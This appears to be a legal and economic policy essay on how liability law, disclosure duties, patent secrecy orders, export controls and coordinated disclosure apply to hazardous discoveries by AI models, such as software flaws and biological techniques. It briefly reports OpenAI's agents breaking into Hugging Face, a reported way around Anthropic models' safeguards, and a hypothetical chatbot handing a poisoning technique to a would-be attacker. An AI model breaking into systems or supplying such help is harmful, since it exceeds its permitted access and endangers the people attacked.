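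Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, extended this reasoning to a company that does not yet know how dangerous its activity is. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, he found that strict liability leads companies to take the right amount of care and do the right amount of investigation. A negligence rule may do the same if courts also require companies to investigate as much as they should. If courts look only at a company's precautions, the company may investigate too much or too little.

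Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 article that a negligence rule can lead companies to investigate too much. A company escapes liability entirely once it meets the required standard of care, so information that helps it meet the standard can be worth more to the company than to society. Their argument assumes that courts apply the correct standard. The example shows the opposite effect because it assumes that courts make mistakes, and that they make different mistakes about companies that knew of a danger and companies that didn't. Real courts do make mistakes about new technology, so the fear of creating evidence seems reasonable, but these models can't show how often it stops a company from testing, which is an empirical question.

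Insurance can weaken the incentive to investigate. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that a company can learn, at no cost, how dangerous its activity is. The company may still prefer not to know, because it would pay more for insurance if it found out that its activity was dangerous, while an uninformed company can insure itself at the average price. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite evidence that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets.

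A law that makes companies disclose what they find can also reduce testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company can pay to learn how much harm its product does, and customers can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or never tested. In a simple illustration, with figures that are not theirs, customers would pay $100 for a harmless product. The actual product is equally likely to do $10 or $30 of harm to each customer, so they will pay $80 if nobody knows the amount.

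If the law requires disclosure, a company that tests can charge $90 after a good result and $70 after a bad one. If the two results are equally likely, the average is $80, which the company could charge without testing, so the test is worth nothing to it. If disclosure is voluntary, a company with a bad result can keep quiet, and customers can't tell it from one that never tested. Suppose half of all companies test. Customers allow for the hidden bad results and pay silent companies about $77. A company that tests then gets $90 or $77, or about $83 on average, compared with $77 if it doesn't test, so the test is worth almost $7 per customer.

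In this simple version everyone buys the product anyway, so the extra tests are a waste. In the full model, some customers change their minds when they learn the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information companies have, but leads them to gather less. The same holds under negligence, because in the model companies take enough care to avoid liability. Under strict liability the two rules have the same effect, because customers know they will be compensated and so don't need to worry about the risk.

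Customers who can protect themselves still want to know about a hazard, so a strictly liable company may gain by telling them even bad news. For example, a software seller that must pay for the damage from a flaw wants its customers to install the patch as soon as possible.

The argument against compulsory disclosure is probably weaker for AI developers than for drug companies. It depends on bad results putting off customers, but most victims of a hazardous discovery would not be the developer's customers, and a model's ability to find flaws in other people's software may attract customers. Testing can also be cheap (the HAWK attack cost $100,000), and a developer that sells security services has to search for flaws anyway. The argument is stronger for tests of whether a model will help people make weapons, since a bad result may keep the product off the market.

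Polinsky and Shavell also acknowledge that compulsory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could dictate how much companies test. This suggests combining a duty to disclose with a duty to test, although regulators rarely know enough to specify every test in advance. In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, the choice between requiring disclosure and relying on later lawsuits depends on whether the company faces substantial liability. Where damages are small, as they seem to be for Find A, lawsuits alone are unlikely to lead to disclosure.

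### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and its preamble includes AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet.

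Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Germany published its law in October, while Austria had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A weakness that lets attackers in can be a defect, and the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker. It may also be liable for failing to supply a security update that the product needed to stay safe. Warnings protect manufacturers less than in the United States, because under the preamble they can't excuse an otherwise defective product by listing its dangers.

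For Find A, this puts pressure on companies that sell products containing the library. It puts no pressure on the volunteers who maintain the library, since the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also does not apply to a developer that finds the flaw and says nothing, because that developer did not make the product.

The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. If attackers used Find A to shut down a hospital, an injured patient could sue the maker of the defective software, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover a ransom or lost income.

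Information is not a product under the directive, so a paper describing Find B can't be a defective product, however dangerous it is. The outcome is less clear if an AI system, which is a product, gives a customer the same description. People harmed by the customer could argue that the system lacked proper safeguards, and the developer could reply that the harm came from information.

The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant documents, with measures to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that seems likely if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of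 these presumptions. Access to documents is a larger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where plaintiffs already have it broadly. The new rules make internal test results riskier for a manufacturer to hold, but they also reduce the benefit of not having them, because a claimant can sometimes win without them.

The rule on undiscoverable defects does more to discourage deliberate ignorance. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was on the market under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew, so refusing to test provides no defence. Member states may remove this defence for at least some products.

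AI discoveries make the word "accessible" harder to apply. Suppose a developer's model finds a software flaw that no other tool can find, and the developer keeps both the model and the flaw secret. The software's manufacturer could argue that the knowledge was not accessible to it, so the developer's secrecy might protect the manufacturer from liability at the expense of the people who were hurt. Once the model is on sale, that argument becomes much weaker, and manufacturers will have a good reason to run the model on their own code. The spread of capable models should therefore make the directive stricter over time, even if its text does not change.

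The directive does little about accidents that happen while a developer tests an unreleased model, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which it withdrew in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October over whether to bring such rules back. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament were in favour, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, for the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Is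 Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also links the renewed interest in liability rules to recent incidents with AI agents.

### Harm that no company could pay for

After a catastrophe, victims may be unable to prove who caused the harm, and the defendant may be unable to pay for it.

A victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's mistake. This is harder when other people are likely to discover the same attack. If thieves steal an attack from a developer and somebody uses the same attack six months later, the developer can argue that the attacker probably found it independently. A developer sued for keeping quiet can argue that a warning would have come too late, or that users would not have installed the patch. Investigators may never learn whether the makers of a biological weapon used an AI model, or which one.

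Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman sue several makers of a drug although she couldn't tell which one had made the pills her mother took. The companies had to pay according to their shares of the market. But the pills were practically identical, while AI models differ in what they can do and how well developers guard them. A court might therefore find market share a poor measure of responsibility.

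Insolvency can undo the benefits of strict liability. In the testing example, a developer worth $20 million could lose no more than that, so never testing would cost it $2 million on average instead of $10 million. Testing and fixing would still cost $2.5 million, so the developer would choose not to test, as would any developer worth less than $25 million. Anthropic and OpenAI are worth far more, but a pandemic could cause trillions of dollars of damage, and their shareholders would lose no more from that than from a smaller disaster that bankrupted the company.

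In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for the most dangerous AI activities, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller accidents that could have been much worse. These measures are meant to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe while they can still pay.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. A developer worth $100 billion would expect to pay only $10 million of that, because the catastrophe would bankrupt it. To make up the missing $90 million, a court would have to impose punitive damages of $9 billion whenever the smaller accident happened.

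That is 900 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more. The plan also requires a jury to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and it works only if a smaller accident that closely enough resembles the catastrophe happens first. A stolen biological technique might cause a catastrophe without any such accident beforehand.

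Ordinary punitive damages fall mainly on companies that knew about a danger, so they give companies a reason not to look for dangers. Weil's punitive damages would be based on the size of the risk and would not require malice or recklessness. Developers would face them whether or not they had tested, and could reduce them only by making their models safer.

Compulsory insurance has a similar advantage if insurers insist on seeing test results before they set a price. The usual precedent is the nuclear industry, where American law has since 1957 required reactor owners to carry insurance and capped what they must pay after an accident. However, insurers have little experience of AI catastrophes to base a price on, and a cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses.

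Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that lawsuits should complement regulation and cannot replace it. A regulator can require a test before anyone gets hurt, and doesn't have to prove afterwards which company's model was to blame. But it has to know what to ask for, and developers usually know much more about their models than the regulator does. Lawsuits can help, because the documents that plaintiffs obtain may show regulators which tests companies ran and which they avoided.

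## When the law punishes or forbids publication

American law rarely punishes anyone for publishing true information that a stranger later uses to hurt people. The First Amendment protects most such speech, and courts are even more reluctant to let the government block a publication in advance. The exceptions depend on the publisher's intent or involve a few subjects, such as nuclear weapons, over which Congress has given officials special powers.

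### Lawsuits and prosecutions after publication

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms that were safe to eat, and both ended up needing liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. Judge Sneed, writing for a federal appeals court in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so strict liability for defective products does not apply to them. The court also found that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate.

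Sneed contrasted books with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. He suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. Under this distinction, a paper describing Find B, the fictional biological technique, would count as a book, while an AI system that guides a customer through the technique might count as a tool.

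The mushroom book's errors hurt its own readers, but a hazardous discovery is dangerous because it is correct, and its victims are usually people who never read about it. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is closer to that situation. James Perry murdered three people in Maryland for money, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin, for aiding the murders.

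The First Amendment protects speech that argues in favour of crime, unless the speech is meant to provoke immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. The appeals court held that this rule protects abstract argument but not detailed instructions from a publisher that means to help murderers. Paladin had made the question unusually easy by conceding that it intended criminals to use the book, which it did to get an early ruling on the constitutional issue. Judge Luttig's opinion suggested that a publisher that could foresee misuse but didn't intend it would probably not be liable. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided the case.

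Criminal law also depends on intent or knowledge. Since 1999, federal law has banned teaching people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing such information, with the intent to further a federal crime of violence. It also bans giving the information to a particular person knowing that the person plans to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Jarrett Smith, an American soldier, received 30 months in 2020 after giving bomb-making instructions to people online, including an undercover agent.

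Biological weapons are weapons of mass destruction under this law, so it could apply to Find B. It does not apply to Find A, the software flaw, but someone who supplied the flaw for a planned break-in could be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. The EU's 2017 directive on terrorism has a similar test, requiring member states to punish people who give instruction in weapons or other methods for the purpose of terrorism, knowing that the learner intends to use it that way.

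A good-faith research paper does not meet these tests. Its authors know that somebody might misuse it, but they don't know of a particular reader who plans to, and they don't want it to happen. If they warned defenders first and left out the most dangerous steps, their records would help to show that they didn't intend harm. The rule also protects a company that publishes Find B for the publicity and gives little thought to the consequences, because carelessness does not count as intent.

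Intent matters because almost any useful knowledge can help a criminal. If foreseeable misuse were enough, a chemistry textbook's author could be liable for a poisoning. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to online services in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their platforms, because the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack.

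The earlier figures for Find B show how little this law restrains a developer. Suppose that full publication would cause $100 million of expected harm, and that victims could recover 1% of it. The developer would gain $5 million in publicity, keep secrets about its search method worth $1 million, and expect to pay $1 million in damages. Publication would therefore be worth $5 million to the developer, compared with $4 million for silence, so it would publish.

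The protection is weaker when the developer deals with one person at a time. If a customer tells a chatbot about a plan to poison people and the chatbot supplies the technique, the developer has not published anything to the world. A company usually counts as knowing what its employees learn at work, but the law is unsettled on whether it also counts as knowing what a customer has typed into its model.

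### Whether AI output counts as speech

The developer also cannot be sure that the First Amendment applies to something a machine wrote. In 2025, the judge who let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead also said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. That was an early ruling by a trial court, and other judges need not follow it.

Whether AI-written text counts as protected speech matters less for a paper than for a chatbot. If a developer's staff read a finding, decide to publish it and release it under the company's name, the company is speaking, even if an AI wrote the first draft. The Supreme Court has also recognised that readers have a right to receive information, which does not depend on who or what produced it. A company whose chatbot answers millions of customers without any staff reading the answers is harder to compare with a publisher.

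In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. If courts decide that neither weights nor chatbot answers are speech, the government will have much more freedom to restrict what AI models do for customers, but still little power over what developers publish.

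### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows defence agencies any application whose disclosure might harm national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would do so, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. The order lasts up to a year, but the agency can ask for renewals indefinitely. An inventor who knowingly breaks the order can lose the right to a patent, be fined up to $10,000 and be imprisoned for up to two years. The inventor can appeal the order to the Secretary of Commerce, and can also ask for compensation.

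*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports 1,171 new secrecy orders among 5.8 million patent applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. Many more orders are in force at any time because agencies keep renewing old ones. About 6,000 were in force in 2022, according to patent office figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. Some orders last for decades. Gross mentions two wartime applications for cryptographic inventions that stayed secret until 2000.

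These orders apply only to inventions in patent applications. Officials learn of an invention through the application, and the government would otherwise publish its description. If a developer never files, the Act does not stop it from publishing the discovery in a journal or on its website. But a developer can't avoid an order by filing abroad first. If the invention was made in the United States, the developer needs a licence to file in another country unless it has already filed in the United States and waited six months.

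Secrecy orders apply only to patent applications, so they are nearly useless against the discoveries that worry officials most, such as attacks on encryption, which nobody has much reason to patent. The NSA did use secrecy orders on cryptography in 1978, but against two inventions for protecting messages: a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. After bad publicity, the government withdrew both orders within months.

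Find B is a more likely target, because a patent on it could be valuable. In the earlier example, in millions of dollars, the developer gained by patenting if 1 + 10q > 4, where q was the chance that the patent would hold up in court. Suppose there is a chance s that officials impose a secrecy order, and that an order destroys the value of the patent. The developer then gains by filing if

1 + 10q(1 − s) > 4

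With q at 80%, an applicant files as long as s is below about 63%, but with q at 40%, it files only if s is below 25%. At the average rate of one order in 5,000, the risk hardly matters, but an applicant with an obviously dangerous technique would expect a much higher rate. If that applicant stays silent, the public is no worse off than under an order, but officials don't find out about the technique.

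An inventor who fears a secrecy order can also publish first and file within the year that American law allows. Once the invention is in print, little is left to keep secret. The inventors of RSA encryption described their system publicly in the summer of 1977 and applied for a patent that December, giving up most foreign patents by doing so. Secrecy orders can therefore encourage either silence or early publication, depending on how much the inventor wants a patent.

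### What wartime secrecy did to invention

There are too few secrecy orders in peacetime to show their wider effects. Gross studied the Second World War, when the patent office issued more than 11,000 of them, on about one application in 25. In fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, it sealed more than half of new applications at the height of the war. Technical staff from four wartime agencies reviewed the applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order, with no appeal. Almost all the orders ended on 30 November 1945.

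Gross used agency archives to identify 8,475 of the secret applications, and compared companies' patenting before and after the war. His main comparison was among companies that had patented before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order. Some had most of their wartime applications sealed, and others only a few. This is a better test than comparing them with companies that received no orders, because those companies probably worked in different fields.

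Companies with a larger share of their patent applications sealed were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. The effect was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts, which had no official customer for inventions they couldn't sell elsewhere.

Patent records can't show whether these companies stopped inventing or just stopped filing. Gross leans towards the first explanation. Png found in research on trade secrets that large companies switch more readily from patents to secrecy, but here the small companies reacted most. Either explanation is a problem for a government that wants to see dangerous inventions early.

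The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

To measure how secrecy affected later inventors, Gross compared patents that had been secret for different lengths of time. Because most secrecy orders ended on the same day, an application from 1941 could stay hidden for four years and a similar one from 1944 for only one. Patents that had been secret for longer received fewer citations from later patents. He concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. For a hazardous discovery, the missing work could include defences as well as weapons.

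The secrecy appears to have held. Gross searched other patents and the wider literature for words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, and found that they were rare until the war ended. This shows only that the inventions stayed out of print. Soviet spies obtained an American proximity fuse in 1944, and a theft like that would not show up in his data.

This success would also be harder to repeat with AI. Wartime newspapers followed a censorship code, and a foreign engineer who guessed how a radar set worked still had to build one. A rival developer needs only a capable model and the right question to find a mathematical weakness, and can use the result at once. But secrecy might also do less harm, at least to the leading developers, since Gross found that it affected large companies less.

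### Nuclear data and *United States v. Progressive*

Congress went much further with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data about designing atomic weapons, and about producing or using the nuclear material in them, until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has no government funding and has never seen a classified document. If an AI system worked out a weapon design from textbooks, its developer would apparently have restricted data on its own computers.

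Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who discloses restricted data with reason to believe it will help a foreign country can go to prison for up to ten years, and the government can ask a court to block the disclosure beforehand. The Act also requires people who make a discovery useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy to report it within 180 days, unless they apply for a patent. No American law treats discoveries in biology or cryptography this way.

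A court order of that kind is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. American courts nearly always refuse to impose one. In 1971 the Supreme Court declined to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

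Eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren decided that the government had met Stewart's test. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and unclassified documents, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish his article. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster, though he accepted that it was not a set of building instructions. He also thought that a mistaken ban would do far less damage than a nuclear war.

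The ban lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article that November. No appeals court ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional, so the case is weak authority for the government. The case also shows that a court order against one publisher can't stop a second person from making the same deductions.

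The government would have a harder case against a developer that wanted to publish the weaknesses announced in December. Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography. The agencies' public statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" would also weaken its case, since Stewart's test requires immediate damage. But the agencies could show a judge classified evidence that a full description would be much more dangerous than the announcement. Publishing an attack that anyone could run on an ordinary computer the next morning might well meet the test.

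Classification is also little help to the government against a developer's independent discovery, because the executive order that governs it lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Classification becomes important when the developer takes a government contract or its staff accept security clearances, because they then promise not to reveal what they learn. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over the profits from a book he published without the agency's review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified.

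### Export controls and published research

The Commerce Department's export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Sending controlled information abroad, or showing it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"), may require a licence. But the rules exempt information that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. They also exempt the results of scientific and mathematical research if the researchers intend to publish them and have not agreed to keep them secret.

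These exemptions protect free speech, but they can make it easier to publish a hazardous discovery than to share it selectively. If Find B is on the control list, its developer may need licences to send the details to three trusted laboratories abroad but none to post them online for everyone. A developer that cares about delay and legal fees therefore has some reason to avoid managed access. The problem is smaller for Find A because, since 2022, the main controls on hacking technology have exempted information that people exchange to report or fix a flaw. EU rules also exempt basic research and public information, although the Dutch government has required an export licence for influenza research.

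The US government used to control the export of encryption programs as if they were weapons. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish one he had written, officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him two to one. It held that the program's source code, the version that programmers read and write, was a form of expression. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and no court reviewed their decisions.

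*Bernstein* is not a binding precedent, although it is often cited as a complete victory for free speech. The appeals court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a final ruling on the issue. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech. The government could probably still require a licence for some publications, but only with clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court.

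On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department tried using export controls against AI models themselves. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's strongest models at the time. This included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

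Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays reports that another American company had prompted the letter by telling senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Four days later it dropped the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

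Lawyers disagreed about whether the letter was lawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful, because customers receive the model's answers but never see its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. But under existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

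Mayer Brown adds that the department had issued three opinions since 2009 treating remote use of software as outside its control, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

Rozenshtein has also suggested that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. Harvard Law Review points out that this theory doesn't fit the June letter, which was about the models. It fits a hazardous discovery much better, because an answer that explains how to produce a listed pathogen is a more natural target for export controls than a general-purpose model.

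A developer deciding whether to tell officials about a danger may care less about the legal argument than about the 18 days without its best products. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticizes the government for having no trusted process for judging such risks and for relying on emergency controls and closed-door pressure. A developer has less reason to keep quiet if it expects a measured response than if it fears a shutdown.

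### The NSA's proposals of December 2026

According to a Reuters story published by Geo News, the NSA's draft rules for AI research on cryptography include security clearances and a first look at significant findings, and would also limit how companies' customers can use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The agency has shared the proposals with AI companies, but Reuters could not establish how broadly they would apply or who would enforce them.

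| Proposal | Power that might support it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security clearances | Government contracts and classification; export controls on foreign staff | A company's independent research is not government information |
| First look for the NSA | Voluntary agreements, or a new reporting law | A duty to wait for permission to publish would be a prior restraint |
| Limits on commercial models | Export controls, for foreign users | Remote use may not be an export, and American users are not covered |

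The government can require clearances from people who use its secrets or work under its contracts. Geo News notes that it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The NSA reportedly asked for a small research team. If that team worked under a contract or used the agency's data, officials could probably classify the results. Export controls could keep foreign employees from seeing some findings, but research that the company intends to publish is exempt. A company that agrees to keep its findings secret may lose that exemption, which would make the findings easier to control.

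Voluntary review before publication has a precedent in cryptography. After disputes over secrecy orders in 1978, a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publishing and let it suggest changes. Davida, whose cipher device the government had briefly made secret, sat on the panel and dissented. Some researchers sent in papers during the 1980s, but researchers were not required to take the agency's advice.

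The government now has more ways to apply pressure. The executive order of 2 June created a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the system is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Congress could make participation compulsory. A law that only required developers to submit a copy of the findings would be easier to defend in court than one that made them wait for approval. An approval requirement would need deadlines and judicial review to answer the objections in *Bernstein*.

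Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they were restricting customers' ability to use their commercial models to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The government does not appear to have a general power to impose such limits on every American user. The president could not easily use emergency sanctions powers instead, because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and a customer suing over the June letter argued that AI output falls into that category.

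VandeHei makes the best case for involving the NSA, arguing that no other federal agency has the staff and technical skill to test the strongest models and deal with a sudden failure of encryption. Fear of Chinese theft is another reason to involve the agency, because AI companies guard their own research. Private cooperation also kept the findings secret for months while the government prepared its warning.

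The case is strongest for a short, private initial review, in which the NSA can help judge how serious a weakness is and which systems need protection first, without giving anything away to attackers. The case for a long halt to research is much weaker. Geo News quotes Soghoian as saying that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", since foreign companies would carry on. One of its sources complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, that is almost two-thirds of the lead, at least in this kind of research.

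Clearances would also exclude people who are good at the work. AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict important research to Americans. One source told Reuters that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, and they would then lose access to it. Researchers who expect that may move to companies in other countries and take with them much of what the rule was supposed to protect.

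*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that having fewer people look for weaknesses would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from large technology companies. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that independent experts as well as industry believe restricting the research would harm national security.

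Castro's historical examples are more persuasive than the general warning. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the proposal. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken cryptography, including by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew. Outside researchers had pointed out the problem with that standard in 2007. That might have been much harder if they had needed clearances.

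That history is a good reason to limit a first look, though not to rule one out. An agency that also breaks codes may prefer to keep a new weakness for its own use. A fixed deadline for telling defenders, and a decision shared with an agency that does no spying, would make this harder. The reported proposals include neither safeguard.

The courts may never get to decide, because a company that pauses its research at the government's request has no order to challenge. Outside cryptographers may want to object, but they can hardly sue over findings they don't know about.

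## Disclosure of flaws that can be fixed

Officials leave the handling of most software flaws to the people who find them and the people who can fix them. Over several decades, these two groups worked out the custom of coordinated disclosure, which AI developers have adopted for the flaws their models find. The custom suits fixable hazards well, but it developed when flaws were hard to find.

### From discovery to publication

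A flaw normally passes through five stages.

1. Discovery. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and works out what an attacker could do with it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a security engineer normally checks the model's work before anyone sends a report.
2. Private report. The finder sends the vendor or the volunteer maintainers a description, steps to reproduce the problem and, ideally, a suggested repair.
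3. Deadline. The finder says when the details will become public. The clock starts with the report, however long ago the discovery was.
4. Patch. The maintainers write a repair, test it and release it, and users install it.
5. Publication. The finder releases the technical details.

The alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes all the details at once. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe disclosing a flaw privately first as accepted good practice because it allows time for repairs, and publishing it later as a way to inform everyone affected. They also point out that hiding a particular attack doesn't stop a criminal from finding the same flaw, because the weakness lies in the system rather than the attack.

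The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors. The team used to add 30 days after a patch to give users time to install it. In November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this with a simpler rule, under which the team publishes each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists.

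| Finder | Deadline now | Deadline later | If attackers are already using the flaw | Wait after a patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | 7 days | None |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 for others, if reported from January 2027 | 7 days | 45 days, falling to 30 |
| OpenAI | None fixed | None fixed | May publish at once | Not specified |

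Google and Anthropic agree that 90 days is now too long, but Anthropic gives maintainers more time for less severe flaws. Silvanovich argues against this because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic also still waits after a patch before publishing details. Silvanovich thinks this wait gives users a false sense of secrecy, since attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Under Google's old rule, a flaw patched on day 85 stayed unpublished until day 115. Google now publishes the details on day 90, which leaves users five days to install the patch.

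OpenAI usually asks for the vendor's consent before it publishes a flaw. It reserves the right to publish without consent if, for example, the vendor is unlikely to act or publication is essential to the public interest. Those exceptions are broad, so a vendor can't be sure of keeping a flaw secret, but it also has no deadline for fixing it.

### Why a deadline works as a threat

A vendor pays for a patch, but its users suffer most of the harm if the patch is late. Suppose patching early costs a vendor an extra $200,000, and news of an unpatched flaw would cost it $1 million in lost customers. If nobody has set a deadline for publishing the flaw, the vendor expects to save money by waiting as long as it thinks the chance of exposure is below 20%. A deadline that the vendor believes will be enforced raises that chance to nearly 100%, so the vendor patches early to avoid the larger loss.

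Project Zero (2019) adopted deadlines after its researchers had let vendors choose the timing for more than a decade. Many flaws had taken over six months to fix, and some were never fixed. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and had published only 95 of them without a patch. Vendors seem to time their patches to the deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the team began offering a 14-day extension, vendors patched 238, or 12%, during the extension.

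The threat was credible because Project Zero rarely relented; it counted ten flaws for which Google had extended the deadline further. But there is no comparison group, and many of the vendors were large companies with the resources to work quickly. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without deadlines, so part of the improvement came from putting off other repairs.

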